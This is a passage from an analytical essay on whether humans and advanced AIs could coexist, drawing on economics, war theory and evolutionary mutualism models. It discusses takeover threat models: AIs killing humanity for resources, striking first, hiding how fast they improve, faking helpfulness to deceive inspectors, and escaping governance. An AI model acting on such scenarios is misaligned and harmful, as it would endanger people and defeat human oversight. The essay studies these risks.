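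People and machines would then mostly use different resources, so both could persist. But the people in Bardi's future are not very well off. Machines and earlier generations have taken most of the ores, and a smaller human population, perhaps of farmers, recycles the ruins of its own cities.

The treeline comparison is weak because trees can't grow above the line at all, whereas a solar panel in Scotland still works but produces less than one in Chile. Machines could start with the best sites and then spread to poorer ones, as human farmers did with soils when they needed more land. If the area of their panels grew by 17 per cent a year, machines that had filled an area the size of Mexico would need an area the size of the Sahara ten years later. Bardi's boundary would hold only if building in space, including the cost of launches and repairs, stayed cheaper than covering more land.

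Nachtrieb and Smith call solar collectors in space "the obvious next step". (Smith works for the rocket company Blue Origin.) Space would allow much more growth, but not endless growth. The sun emits about 2.2 billion times as much light as Earth intercepts. If energy use grew by 17 per cent a year, it would take 137 years to go from using all of Earth's sunlight to using all of the sun's. Collectors around the sun could begin to shade Earth long before then.

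### Would anyone bother to take Earth's sunlight?

Some optimists say that the solar system is so large that a superintelligence would have no use for Earth. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI for more than two decades, replied in 2024 that having plenty of resources wouldn't make it willing to give some up. Earth receives about 0.000000045 per cent of the sun's light. Bernard Arnault, who runs the luxury-goods group LVMH, has a fortune of 170 billion dollars. The same share of that is 77 dollars, and Arnault won't give a stranger 77 dollars just because he can afford to. An AI that surrounded the sun with solar collectors would lose a little energy by leaving a gap for Earth, so it would leave one only if it cared about something there.

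This argument is a good reply to the claim that size alone will protect people. It assumes that at least one AI will always want more resources. Yudkowsky thinks this is likely because companies profit from systems that pursue hard goals persistently and will keep building them.

His colleague Nate Soares adds in *But why would the AI kill us?* that an indifferent AI could use both Earth and the sun. Citing a figure from memory, he says that burning everything alive on a square metre of land would yield about ten times the energy of a day's sunlight there. If so, destroying the biosphere for fuel would gain the AI about ten days of Earth's sunlight, which is a weak motive unless it is in a great hurry. Soares also gives a stronger motive, that people who have built one superintelligence could build another to oppose it.

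In the discussion below that post, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano accepted that a completely indifferent AI might kill everyone, but doubted that an AI would be completely indifferent. He guessed that an AI would gain between a billionth and a trillionth more resources by killing humanity. A trillionth of what the world produces in a year is about 100 dollars, and people spend far more than that on wildlife they will never see. If the gain is that small, even a very slight concern for humans would be enough for an AI to spare them.

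Both arguments can be right, since Yudkowsky's is about an AI that doesn't care about humans at all and Christiano's is about one that cares a little. The two writers disagree about how likely slight concern is and whether it would help us. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI could easily care in the wrong way. People who love nature might still remove its parasites if they could, and an AI that liked humans might likewise keep an edited version of them. It might also digitize everyone's brain to save space.

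Ryan Greenblatt makes a similar distinction in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, although he is more hopeful. He estimates that preserving Earth would probably take less than a billionth of the resources AIs would eventually control, and that keeping people only as uploads (working computer copies of their brains) would take perhaps a trillionth. A slightly kind AI might therefore let the oceans boil and keep only a remnant of humanity alive in a shelter.

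Greenblatt's and Christiano's figures for what an AI would give up by protecting Earth are guesses, and they compare that loss with everything the AI could gain over a very long future. The loss could look much larger to an AI in a hurry. Both mention the case in which rival AIs race to expand. If going a few days faster decides which AI gets most of the solar system, one that slows down to protect Earth could lose nearly everything. So the argument that an AI would give up little by protecting Earth works best for a single AI with no competitors.

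### Copies and the Malthusian limit

In 1798, the English clergyman Thomas Malthus argued that human populations tend to grow until there is barely enough food for each person. The economist Robin Hanson applied this argument to uploads, or software copies of human minds, in 1994. Much the same argument applies to any software that can run and maintain itself.

Let s be one copy's subsistence cost in energy and hardware. While each copy has more than s, some of them can pay for further copies. Numbers stop rising when the total resources R are only just enough for everyone:

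N = R / s.

If R grows, N grows until each share is back at s.

Digital minds could use up a surplus of resources very quickly by copying themselves. If each copy starts with a thousand times what it needs and the number of copies doubles every month, the surplus will be gone in about ten months, because ten doublings multiply the number by 1,024. Malthus thought a well-fed human population could double in 25 years. At that rate, ten doublings would take 250 years, which would give farmers time to raise their harvests.

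Copies can multiply this fast only while there is spare hardware to run them. After that, their numbers can grow only as fast as factories produce chips, and the IEA expects a shortage of one essential kind of memory to last through at least 2027. The pressure on people begins then, because more copies would require more factories, power plants and mines.

Whether people could survive competition with machines depends partly on how much each needs to subsist. According to the IEA, a simple text query typically uses less electricity than a television running for the same time. A television draws about 100 watts, close to what a human body uses. But the world has about 2,000 square metres of cropland per person, while 10 square metres of solar farm can supply 100 watts. By these figures, a person needs 200 times as much land as a machine that runs on 100 watts, so in an open market for land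 the machine could keep paying long after people could not.

This comparison is only rough, because answering a text query is a much smaller task than running a mind, and nobody knows how much power a digital mind would need. If it needed 20 kilowatts, it would use as much land as a person, not counting its chips. Machines are also likely to need fewer resources as chips and programs improve, while human bodies will need about as much food as they do now.

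### What would break the Malthusian argument?

Malthus predicted the next two centuries poorly. Production grew faster than population, and as people became richer they chose to have fewer children. Digital minds might also prefer not to multiply. But this preference would protect others only if nearly all lineages shared it, because selection favours those that don't. Selection could in principle also reverse the fall in human birth rates, though that would take many generations.

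Machine minds might use their surplus to grow larger or think faster instead of copying themselves. The formula for N would then no longer hold, but this wouldn't help humans if the machines' total use of land and energy stayed the same.

Ownership could protect people more directly. People who have to compete for everything they use end up at subsistence, but a person with secure title to a farm could live well however crowded the rest of the economy became. The machines would have to respect that title when the land was worth far more to them than to its owner.

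The most direct remedy is to control copying, whether through law, an agreement among the machines or one authority strong enough to stop everyone else. The control would have to be nearly complete. If one copy in a million kept doubling every month while the rest stopped multiplying, its descendants would match the rest in number after 20 months, provided they could get the hardware. A limit on hardware would probably be easier to enforce, because only a handful of factories can make the most advanced chips.

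## Could trade and law keep both sides alive?

An AI that could outbid people for land might still gain by hiring them. According to the principle of comparative advantage, which the economist David Ricardo published in 1817, two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything.

Suppose that in one day a machine can write 100 programs or do 10 repairs, while a person can write 1 program or do 4 repairs. Both want some of each. The machine gives up 10 programs for each repair it does, while the person gives up only a quarter of a program. Both gain from trading at any rate between those two figures. At 3 programs per repair, the person can do repairs all day and trade 2 of the 4 to the machine for 6 programs. The machine then has more time to write programs.

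| | Each works alone and splits the day evenly | They trade |
|---|---|---|
| Machine | 50 programs, 5 repairs | 64 programs, 5 repairs |
| Person | half a program, 2 repairs | 6 programs, 2 repairs |

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, imagine an AI that wants only to find prime numbers. It could maintain its own computers better than any human, but it might still pay people to do it, because maintenance would take resources it could use to find primes. There are infinitely many primes, so it would always have a better use for those resources.

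### When food costs more than a person can earn

Comparative advantage guarantees gains from trade, but one party may still earn too little to live on. In the example above, the machine has no use for the land that feeds the person. Now suppose that land could power another machine, as it could if each drew about 20 kilowatts. The new machine would write 100 programs a day, so its owner could pay up to 100 programs a day in rent, leaving aside the cost of chips. The person can earn at most 40 a day, because nobody will pay more than 10 programs for a repair that a machine could do in the time it takes to write 10. The person therefore can't afford food, despite still having a comparative advantage in repairs.

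Faster programming by the machines wouldn't help. If a machine can write P programs a day, then

highest wage = 4 × P/10

highest rent = P.

The wage is 40 per cent of the rent whatever P is, because the person does 40 per cent as many repairs as the machine. To keep the land, the person would have to do more repairs in a day than the machine that the land could power. So when people and machines depend on the same scarce land or energy, people need to get more done with that resource than machines do in at least one task. Salib and Goldstein reach the same conclusion, arguing that an AI short of energy would do its own repairs and leave people to "starve in the dark".

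### What happened to working horses

Horses could still pull carts after motor vehicles arrived, but for most of them, the work was no longer worth the cost of keeping them. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules in 1915, when roughly a quarter of its harvested cropland grew their feed. By 1960, it had about 3 million.

The economist Noah Smith (2024), in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, thinks the main problem with keeping horses was that they took up city land and people's time, which had both become more valuable in other uses. He thinks feed was a smaller problem because food was getting cheaper.

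Horses owned nothing, couldn't vote and didn't control their own breeding. Their decline is therefore a fair warning for people who live only on their labour, but a weaker one for people with savings and political rights. The United States still has several million horses, mostly because people enjoy riding them.

### Scarce chips or scarce energy?

Smith thinks people could keep well-paid jobs even if AI became better at everything, because AI needs computing power and people don't. Suppose a certain amount of computing power can produce $1,000 of value in a doctor's appointment or $2,000 in electrical engineering, while a human doctor produces only $200 in the same appointment. Hiring the human still makes sense, because using the AI as a doctor would mean giving up $2,000 of engineering. Smith adds that cheaper chips wouldn't change this, because a richer society would find even more valuable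 uses for them. Econlib's *AI and comparative advantage* makes the same argument, that time limits what people can do while computing power limits what AI can do.

A shortage of chips would also lower the rent in the land example, because land that could power another machine is worth little to an AI with no chips to put there. But Smith accepts that his argument fails if energy is the limit, since people need energy too. When he reposted *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* in 2026, he called for laws to stop data centres from taking too much of the land and energy that people need.

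He expects chips to remain the bottleneck partly because of Rock's law, the observation that the cost of a chip factory doubles every four years. But that observation was made in an economy where people build the factories. If machines could build them, more energy and minerals would mean more chips, and energy could become the limit after all.

Steve Newman replied to Smith in *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies* that the theory of comparative advantage depends on simplifying assumptions that do not hold when AI is very strong. *Why I'm worried about job loss* objects more narrowly that the theory does not predict wages, the number of jobs or who gets the gains.

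Other economists have asked how long human labour will stay scarce. Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz argued in 2018 that earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left people to do more complex ones, whereas AI might compete with people at nearly all mental work. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) relies on this argument. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), Korinek and Donghyun Suh model the arrival of artificial general intelligence, AI that can do any work people can. In their model, wages stay high while labour is scarcer than machines. Whether wages later collapse depends on whether the complexity of human tasks has a limit.

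*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) describes a 2025 model by Pascual Restrepo in which wages settle at the cost of the computing power needed to do the same work, and labour's share of income approaches zero. That share can fall without wages falling. The world's AI chips can perform roughly 10²² operations a second. If 10¹⁵ a second is enough to match a human brain, as Carlsmith thinks more likely than not, eight billion human brains can do about 800 times as much as all those chips. If the chips reached 10²⁶ operations a second, people would supply only about 7 per cent of the combined computing power, though each person could still earn as much as before. But if computing power became cheap while land became expensive, the wage in Restrepo's model could fall below subsistence.

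*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* changes one assumption to reflect that moving and handling objects, though easy for people, can take a great deal of computing power. If these tasks take enough computing power, people keep some of that work and a positive share of income.

### Living on wages and living on property

People who own enough property don't need wages. In the land example, the plot's owner could rent it out for up to 100 programs a day, and would get richer as the machines improved. But the World Inequality Lab estimates that the poorer half of the world's adults own only about 2 per cent of its wealth. Most people would need a share of the property, or payments from those who have it, before wages stopped supporting them.

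Owners can also lose influence while they get richer. Smith assumes that people own the AIs, but he worries that AIs might come to own property themselves. Suppose people start with 99 per cent of all capital, AIs have 1 per cent, and capital earns 10 per cent a year. If people spend half their income and AIs reinvest all of theirs, the AIs will own half of all capital after about 99 years. By then, people will be about 125 times as rich as at the start.

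Kulveit and colleagues call this kind of change relative disempowerment. They distinguish it from absolute disempowerment, in which AIs price people out of necessities, much as the robot firms do in Moravec's scenario. In the relative case, people could live very well as long as their property was secure.

### Why fight when both sides could share?

Salib and Goldstein adapt an example from the study of war. In it, people and AIs are equally likely to win a war that would destroy 20 per cent of the resources they are fighting over. Each side can expect 40 per cent from fighting, which is half of the remaining 80. Both would therefore prefer any peaceful split that gave each more than 40 per cent.

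Wars still happen, sometimes because one side misjudges the other's strength, which is why Salib and Goldstein would not give AIs a general right to privacy. Wars can also happen because the two sides want something that can't be divided, such as the position of dominant species that Altman had in mind.

Another cause of war is the commitment problem, which the political scientist James Fearon analysed in 1995. Suppose people and AIs compete for 100 units of resources a year for ten years. People would have an 80 per cent chance of winning a war in the first year, but from the second year the AIs would have that chance. A war would permanently destroy a fifth of the resources.

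| | People's expected total | AIs' expected total |
|---|---|---|
| War in the first year | 640 | 160 |
| A 70–30 split that lasts ten years | 700 | 300 |
| The most people can expect if the AIs can break the deal | 424 | 576 |

Both sides would do better with the 70–30 split than with war. But from the second year, the AIs could expect 64 units a year from fighting, so they would no longer accept 30. People who foresaw this would do better to attack at once, even if the AIs offered them everything in the first year, because they would have no guarantee for the other nine years.

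Salib and Goldstein suggest that the First World War may have begun this way. The danger is greater with AI if its power grows faster than a country's normally does. An AI that expected to be attacked would also have a reason to hide how fast it was improving.

### Letting AIs own property and make contracts

Companies now own the AIs they develop and can delete or retrain any whose goals differ from their own. Salib and Goldstein argue that the threat of legal punishment does little more to deter an AI that already expects this. Their model begins with a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, although both would be better off at peace.

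| | AIs attack | AIs leave people alone |
|---|---|---|
| People attack | 1,000 each | people 5,000, AIs 0 |
| People leave AIs alone | people 0, AIs 5,000 | 3,000 each |

The simplest remedy would be to give AIs a right not to be deleted. Salib and Goldstein doubt this would work, because people would lose whatever the AIs gained and so would be tempted to revoke the right later.

They propose instead letting AIs own property, make contracts and sue for damage, as companies already can. An agreement not to fight would be useless, because after a successful attack there might be no court to enforce it. But courts could enforce ordinary deals, such as a new vaccine in return for computing power. In their model, each deal gives each side 3 units, so after 1,667 deals each side has gained more from trade than the 5,000 units it could get from a surprise attack.

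This calculation counts future deals as fully as present ones. Salib and Goldstein say that discounting would generally just mean that more deals were needed, but that holds only if the discount is very small. If each deal counts for δ times as much as the one before, an endless series is worth

3 / (1 − δ),

which is more than 5,000 only if δ is above 0.9994. With one deal a day, an AI that saw more than about a 20 per cent chance each year of trade ending would do better to attack. The payoffs are only illustrative, but peace in this model depends on AIs expecting trade with people to last. Salib and Goldstein accept that their proposal would fail if people had nothing left to offer.

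Even if trade is worth more than war, a side that expects an attack will want to strike first. They therefore recommend granting these rights before AIs are dangerous, to show that people intend to trade.

A serious objection is that these rights could speed up the shift in power. An AI with money could buy chips, political influence or weapons. It might trade peacefully for years and attack only when people could no longer win.

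Salib and Goldstein accept that this could happen, and propose legal duties to prevent it. The law would bar AIs from improving themselves without human oversight and from buying weapons or political influence, and it might require them to record how they used computing power. An AI with property would have something to lose, so fines could deter it. People could also prepare to stop producing advanced chips if AIs attacked. Stopping production would probably harm the AIs more than it harmed people.

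They argue that rights can't make war more likely, because without rights it is almost certain. But their model is about AIs that are hard to control and whose goals already conflict with people's. If developers could keep AIs under control or give them goals that people share, property rights would create an unnecessary risk. The legal duties also have a commitment problem, because AIs that became strong enough could ignore them, as colonial governments ignored treaties.

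### Losing protection without a war

*Our Evolutionary Past Can Teach Us about AI's Future*, a 2023 opinion piece in Scientific American, imagines two states run by AIs, in which people no longer do useful work. One spends heavily on its people's pleasures, while the other invests in resources and technology. The second becomes more powerful and might conquer the first. Eventually it might get rid of its own people too.

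How quickly this happens depends on how much it costs to support people. Suppose each state's economy would grow by 20 per cent a year if the state reinvested everything. If one state spends a fifth of this growth on people, its economy grows by 16 per cent a year, and a rival that reinvests everything will have an economy twice as large after about 20 years. If it spends only a thousandth, the rival's economy will be less than 2 per cent larger after a century. A very rich state could therefore support people comfortably without falling far behind, provided their demands didn't grow as fast as the economy. A weaker state can also survive if it can make conquest too damaging to the attacker, as nuclear weapons do today.

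Kulveit and colleagues worry more about what could happen within a state. They argue that economies and governments serve people partly because they need people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. In the United States, about 60 per cent of national income goes to labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy. If AI did most of the work, workers would earn less and companies would have less reason to make what people wanted.

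A government that lived on taxes from AI companies would also depend less on its citizens. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a government to rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue and tend to be less responsive to their people. If machines replaced police officers and soldiers, there might be nobody to refuse an order to fire on protesters. Even payments meant to protect people could weaken them by making them dependent on a government that didn't need them.

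Kulveit and colleagues call this process gradual disempowerment. Nobody has to plan it, because it works through the same competitive pressure that Hendrycks describes. Estep (2026), in *Instrumental succession*, argues that AIs don't need to seek power either. Companies already obtain chips, energy and money for their AI systems, protect them from attack and hand them more decisions, because the companies benefit.

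*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such scenarios for assuming that progress in AI will continue without interruption. If progress stalled before AI could replace officials and soldiers, governments would still need people.

Oil wealth doesn't always weaken democracy. Norway was already an established democracy when it found large oil reserves in 1969, and it has stayed democratic and put much of the money into a public fund. Strong institutions can survive a source of income that doesn't depend on most citizens' work, at least if the institutions come first. Retired people also offer some hope, because they do little paid work but can vote for parties that protect their pensions. But people still run Norway's ministries and army, and election results everywhere take effect because officials and soldiers respect them. No country has yet shown that its institutions would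 protect people if machines did all the work of government and the military.

Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of the economy and how many important decisions it makes, so that people can notice the change early. They also say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping it.

### Is it fair to limit how many AIs there are?

The obvious way to protect people from competition is to limit the number of AIs. Salib and Goldstein would not give AIs a right to reproduce. They warn that unrestricted copying could leave people vastly outnumbered by AIs able to coordinate against them, and cite Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom's *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2021) on how easily digital minds could be copied. Shulman and Bostrom have also proposed ways for people and sentient AIs to live together.

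Copying would be a problem for democracy even if AIs were friendly. If a million AIs had the vote, doubling their number 13 times would give them about 8 billion votes, roughly one for every human alive. A country that gave AIs the vote would have to limit copying or give up the rule that each individual has an equal vote.

If AIs are sentient, though, a limit on reproduction restricts beings with interests of their own. In 1942, the US Supreme Court called reproduction "one of the basic civil rights of man" when it struck down a law that allowed the state to sterilise some criminals. Salib and Goldstein say they consider only human safety, and that AI welfare may eventually matter too.

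How much a limit would harm an AI depends partly on what the AI wants. Some AIs might not care whether anyone copied them. Similarly, Salib and Goldstein suggest that it may not be wrong to deny privacy to AIs that don't value it.

A limit on the number of AIs would be fairer if governments set it before the population grew, because they would not have to delete existing AIs to meet it.

Limiting how often AIs can copy themselves might be unfair if people could have as many children as they liked. A rule for both could require anyone who creates a new mind to provide enough for it to live on, as parents already must for their children. This would slow reckless copying, but it wouldn't protect people from rich AIs that could afford to support billions of copies.

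Governments could instead limit the resources AIs can use, for example by reserving enough land and energy for people and letting AIs decide how to use the rest. That would protect people without controlling anyone's reproduction or having to decide whether a thousand small copies count as more than one large one.

Someone who cares only about total happiness might object even to this. If the land that feeds one person could support ten contented AIs, reserving it for the person would seem wasteful. The best reply is that people already alive have a claim to go on living that minds nobody has created don't have. A resource limit also wouldn't necessarily protect the AIs from each other. They could keep copying themselves until each had barely enough to run, and if they were sentient, their hardship would matter too.

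## Does dependence on humans protect them?

Trade and law protect people only while AIs gain from trading or somebody enforces the law. People might be safer if AIs couldn't survive without them, which is roughly why Samuel Butler expected machines to be kind. In biology, a mutualism is a relationship between two species that helps both survive or reproduce. Bees and flowers have one, and so do people and many of their gut bacteria.

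In the competition equations, two species are mutualists when both competition coefficients are negative, which means each species increases the number of the other that can be supported. Suppose that on the island that can support 100 residents or 1,000 newcomers, each newcomer makes room for 0.05 of a resident and each resident makes room for one newcomer. The populations then settle at about 158 residents and 1,158 newcomers. But helping usually reduces the helper's own reproduction, so a partner that took the benefit without helping in return would reproduce more. The coefficients stay negative only if something prevents that advantage.

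### How mutualisms last and how they break down

Some species withhold resources from partners that stop helping. Soybeans house bacteria in small lumps on their roots, feed them sugar and get nitrogen in return. In 2003, Toby Kiers and her colleagues replaced the air around the roots with a gas mixture that contained no nitrogen, so the bacteria couldn't supply any. The plants apparently let less oxygen into the lumps, and the bacteria reproduced about half as much. Sanctions like this mean that helpful bacteria leave more descendants than unhelpful ones.

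A partner also tends to stay helpful if it can reproduce only when the other does. Mitochondria, the parts of a cell that release energy from food, descend from free-living bacteria and now pass from mother to child. A mitochondrion that badly weakens a woman will have few descendants, because it can reach the next generation only through her children.

A mutualism can break down when one side stops needing the other's service. The whistling thorn, an East African acacia, houses ants in its hollow thorns and feeds them nectar. In return, the ants attack animals that browse on the tree. *Breakdown of an Ant-Plant Mutualism Follows the Loss of Large Herbivores* (Palmer et al., 2008) reports on plots in Kenya where fences had kept out all large wild plant-eaters for ten years. The trees inside no longer needed the ants' protection, and they made fewer hollow thorns and less nectar.

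The most common ant, an aggressive defender that depends on the tree's thorns and nectar, occupied over 30 per cent fewer trees inside the fences. Its colonies were about half the usual size, and its workers responded less fiercely to disturbance. A rival ant that needs neither doubled its share of the trees. It nests in holes made by wood-boring beetles and encourages the beetles to attack the tree. Trees with this ant grew more slowly and died at twice the normal rate.

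The trees cut back their support for the ants that guarded them and ended up worse off. They respond to how much animals browse on them, but can't foresee which ants will replace the ones they lose. An AI could foresee more, but competition with other AIs might still make it drop a partner that would have been useful later.

Another ant species kept most of its rewards even without large animals nearby. It prunes the tree's buds, which probably affects the tree much as browsing does, so the tree keeps making nectar. People might likewise protect themselves by keeping AIs dependent on something that only people supply, such as new chips. But an AI, unlike the tree, could work out what was being done to it and look for another supplier.

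### When helping people pays

Lo and Zhao built a mathematical model to find out when natural selection would favour AIs that help the people they depend on. The AIs in the model don't plan or care about anything.

The model divides AIs into lineages, such as families of systems that share weights and infrastructure. A generation is one cycle of training and deployment, which takes three months to a year, so 25 to 120 AI generations fit into one human generation. In each cycle, a copy either spends some of its resources on providing a service to people or spends all of them on making more copies.

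A fault in shared weights, a power failure or a coordinated shutdown could also stop every copy in a lineage at once. People would then restore some copies, and the lineage may be able to restore others itself, but the rest would leave no successors.

Suppose helpful AIs make people richer, and people then build more data centres. All lineages can use the data centres, but only the helpful ones have paid for them. If helping costs a lineage a tenth of its growth in each cycle, it will shrink relative to an equally capable selfish rival. After 50 cycles, its size compared with the rival's will be

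(1 − 0.10)⁵⁰ ≈ 0.005

times what it was at the start. Both lineages might die without people, but the selfish one still wins. Dependence on people is therefore not enough to favour helping.

The outcome changes if people mainly restore the copies that helped them. In that case, a lineage that never helps grows fastest in ordinary times but loses nearly everything in a failure. Because growth multiplies from one cycle to the next, a single failure can wipe out the gains of many good cycles. Helping insures a lineage against that loss, and the lineages that do best in the long run have some copies that help and others that don't.

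The simplest case is one in which people restore only helpful copies and the lineage can't repair itself. Let f be the share of copies that help, p the probability of a failure in any cycle, and c the cost of helping. A failure multiplies the lineage by an amount proportional to f, and an ordinary cycle multiplies it by an amount proportional to 1 − cf. Apart from a constant, its long-run growth rate is

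p ln f + (1 − p) ln(1 − cf),

which is highest at f = p/c.

### The formula for the helpful share

In general, people make mistakes and AIs can do some repairs. If people restore AIs after failures but don't reward them in ordinary times, natural selection favours

helpful share = p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s)/r − (1 − p)(hA/hH)/r,

with r = 2s − 1. A result below 0 counts as 0, and a result above 1 counts as 1. The symbols have these meanings:

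- p is the probability that a cycle brings a shared failure.
- c is the fraction of its resources for copying that a copy gives up by helping.
- s is people's targeting accuracy, the probability that they restore a helpful copy. They restore an unhelpful one with probability 1 − s.
- r is the difference between those two probabilities. It is 1 when targeting is perfect and 0 when people take no account of how a copy behaved.
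- hH is human restoration capacity, the number of copies in the next cycle that result from people restoring one copy.
- hA is self-repair capacity, the number of copies in the next cycle that a failed copy leaves without human help.

The term p/c is the value of helping as a way to survive. The other two terms reduce that value because unhelpful copies can also survive through people's mistakes or by repairing themselves.

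Suppose a failure comes in one cycle out of 50 (p = 0.02) and helping costs a tenth of a copy's resources (c = 0.10):

| Targeting accuracy (s) | Self-repair relative to human capacity (hA/hH) | Helpful share |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 0.20 |
| 95% | 0 | about 0.15 |
| 90% | 0 | about 0.08 |
| 85% | 0 | 0 |
| 100% | 0.10 | about 0.10 |
| 95% | 0.10 | about 0.04 |
| 100% | above about 0.20 | 0 |

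Even with perfect targeting and no self-repair, only a fifth of the copies help. Once self-repair passes about 20 per cent of human capacity, no copies help, however accurate the targeting is. Making AIs more reliable also weakens the incentive to help. If failures were half as frequent, the share in the top row would fall to 0.10.

Rewards in ordinary times work much better. Let B be the reward for a copy that people judge helpful, as a fraction of what a copy normally produces. All copies help if

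rB ≥ c.

This resembles Hamilton's rule for helping relatives, with the accuracy of targeting in place of relatedness. At 95 per cent accuracy and a cost of 0.10, a reward of about 11 per cent is enough to offset the cost. Customers already pay for AI services, so the case without rewards may be too pessimistic for today's market. But customers pay for services that help them, and the same services might harm other people.

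### Enough help to survive

Even if natural selection keeps some AIs helpful, people may still die out. Lo and Zhao assume that helpful copies raise human population growth, that the others lower it, and that both effects strengthen as AIs become more numerous relative to people. If there is no limit to these effects, people eventually need a helpful share above

harm / (benefit + harm),

where benefit is what a helpful copy adds to human growth and harm is what an unhelpful one takes away. If the benefit is twice the harm, a third of the copies have to help. The best share in the table, 0.20, would be enough only if the benefit was more than four times the harm. If AI's influence has a limit, people's own growth can make up for some of the harm, so they need less help.

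The two populations can also reinforce each other's growth or decline. More people can restore more copies, which makes helping more valuable, and more help lets the human population grow. Lo and Zhao simulated this with AIs that could do some repairs. The required share of helpful AIs was 0.32, and the simulation started below it. In one run, five failures during the first human generation slowed the AIs' growth. The human population grew, and the helpful share soon passed 0.32. Another run had only one early failure, so the AIs multiplied faster and the human population declined towards zero.

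The two runs had the same starting numbers and parameters, and differed only in when the failures happened. Humans survived in 52 per cent of 1,000 such runs, where survival means that the helpful share passed 0.32 within ten human generations. This shows how much luck can matter in the model, but it isn't an estimate of humanity's chances.

Lo and Zhao also tried 400,000 combinations of values for the failure rate, how much helpers give up, and other quantities. Natural selection favoured enough help in only 2.4 per cent of them, even with no self-repair. A reward of 20 per cent in ordinary times raised the figure to 36.4 per cent. Lo and Zhao chose the ranges of values as illustrations, so these percentages aren't probabilities either.

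### How the protection disappears

AIs could become less dependent on humans by learning to repair themselves. In the model, a lineage can use its resources to help people, who restore it in return, or to learn to restore itself. When self-repair gives more protection for the same resources, natural selection favours only self-repair, and helping drops to zero. This change can be abrupt, so people would have little warning even after a long record of helpful behaviour.

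Growth in the number of AIs can have the same effect without any better technology. If people can restore only a fixed total, each copy's share shrinks as the AI population grows. If self-repair is 1 per cent of human capacity per copy, then with perfect targeting and the values in the table, helping would end once there were about 20 times as many AIs. If the AIs still needed people to keep growing, failures would then reduce their numbers and helping could return. Otherwise, it would end permanently. But some kinds of restoration are not limited to a fixed total, because one software patch can repair a million copies.

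People can also undermine the arrangement. Checking which AIs were helpful takes effort, and people who don't check benefit from the helpful AIs too. If everyone benefits equally, natural selection among people removes those who check. Suppose those who check are 95 per cent accurate and everyone else restores copies at random. With the values in the table and no self-repair, about 79 per cent of people have to check before natural selection favours any help from the AIs. Checking can survive if those who do it keep some of the benefit to themselves, but only if enough people already check.

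The model is less convincing when it treats checking as a habit that children inherit, because people pay for food inspectors and accident investigators through taxes, which makes free riding harder. Governments and companies neglecting this work is a greater danger than the people who do it having fewer children.

Punishing unhelpful AIs doesn't always make them help. In one of Lo and Zhao's examples, inspectors misjudge a tenth of the copies, helping uses 10 per cent of a copy's resources, and faking help uses 15 per cent. Real help spreads only if the penalty removes between about 12 and 56 per cent of a copy's offspring. If the penalty is smaller, AIs do best by not helping despite it. If it is larger, they do best by faking, because inspectors sometimes punish honest helpers by mistake but never catch the fakers. This supports Müller and colleagues' point against Boudry that breeders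 who see only outward behaviour may select for the wrong thing.

### AIs that cannot repair themselves

People are much better protected if AIs can't repair themselves at all. As the human population falls, fewer people can restore copies, so each failure does more damage to the AIs. The AIs then become fewer and do less harm, which gives people a chance to recover. Lo and Zhao prove that under their assumptions the human population can't decline steadily to zero, even if too few AIs help to sustain it. In one simulation, the human population fell, the AIs collapsed, the human population recovered, and then the AIs began to grow again.

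In this case, people survive because humanity's decline harms the AIs, not because the AIs hold back. If people could no longer restore AIs, and failures came in one cycle out of 50, a failure would have about a 64 per cent chance of wiping out the AIs within 50 cycles.

A population that never reaches zero in the model could still go extinct in practice. The equations allow a population to recover from a tiny fraction of a person, but a few thousand real survivors could die out through bad luck or low birth rates, as the Neanderthal simulations showed.

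### How far to trust the model

The most useful result is that helping spreads only if the AIs that help gain more from it than their rivals do. The same is true of the bacteria on soybean roots, and it would apply to AIs even if the details of the formula were wrong.

The conclusions about human survival are much weaker. Lo and Zhao assume a formula for human growth instead of deriving it from food, land, incomes or births. Birth rates have generally fallen as people got richer, so an AI that greatly benefited people might not increase the population at all. The formula also omits how AIs would harm people, which matters because a shortage of farmland and a war would call for very different remedies.

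The model also treats helpfulness as a single number, whereas a real AI might cure diseases while its data centres took water from farms, or serve its owner well at everyone else's expense. People may restore an AI because it is well liked, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o when users missed its warmth. By the model's standard, that would be accurate targeting only if the warmth was good for users.

No parameter in the model comes from data. Lo and Zhao acknowledge that they have no record of the kind of shared failure p represents, and they call their thresholds theoretical conditions, not forecasts.

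The protection also depends on copies acting independently, and is much more fragile if they act together. Copies of one model often respond alike, and if the whole lineage does the same thing in each cycle, it can't insure itself by having only some copies help. With the values in the table and perfect targeting, helping would then end once self-repair passed about 0.6 per cent of human capacity, compared with 20 per cent if copies act independently. With no self-repair, helping would continue only if people's targeting were more than 99.4 per cent accurate.

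### Mutualism with governance

Chakraborty (2026), in *A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human–AI Coexistence*, is more hopeful, partly because the model includes institutions from the start. In the model, people and AIs interact physically, psychologically and socially, and each supplies some of what the other needs. Conflict reduces these benefits, and governance makes the relationship more stable. Chakraborty proves that, under certain conditions, the two sides settle into the same stable balance whatever their initial state.

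In Chakraborty's simulations, well-governed mutualism scored high on an index of coexistence, with almost no domination. Too little or too much governance led to domination, a relationship stuck at a low level of benefit, or too little freedom to develop. The paper therefore recommends arrangements that people can challenge and reverse, and argues that obedience is the wrong goal for AIs that learn and adapt.

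Chakraborty's model shows how governance could stabilise a mutualism if somebody provided it. Lo and Zhao model whether AIs would keep helping and whether people would keep doing the work of governance. A stable balance in Chakraborty's equations is therefore little reassurance if AIs could escape the governance or change the institutions behind it.

### Merging into one individual

A more permanent solution might be for people and AIs to be able to reproduce only together, as complex cells and their mitochondria do. Biologists call this kind of merger a major transition in individuality, because natural selection starts to act on the combination as well as on its parts. Complex cells began when two kinds of microbe merged, one of which became mitochondria.

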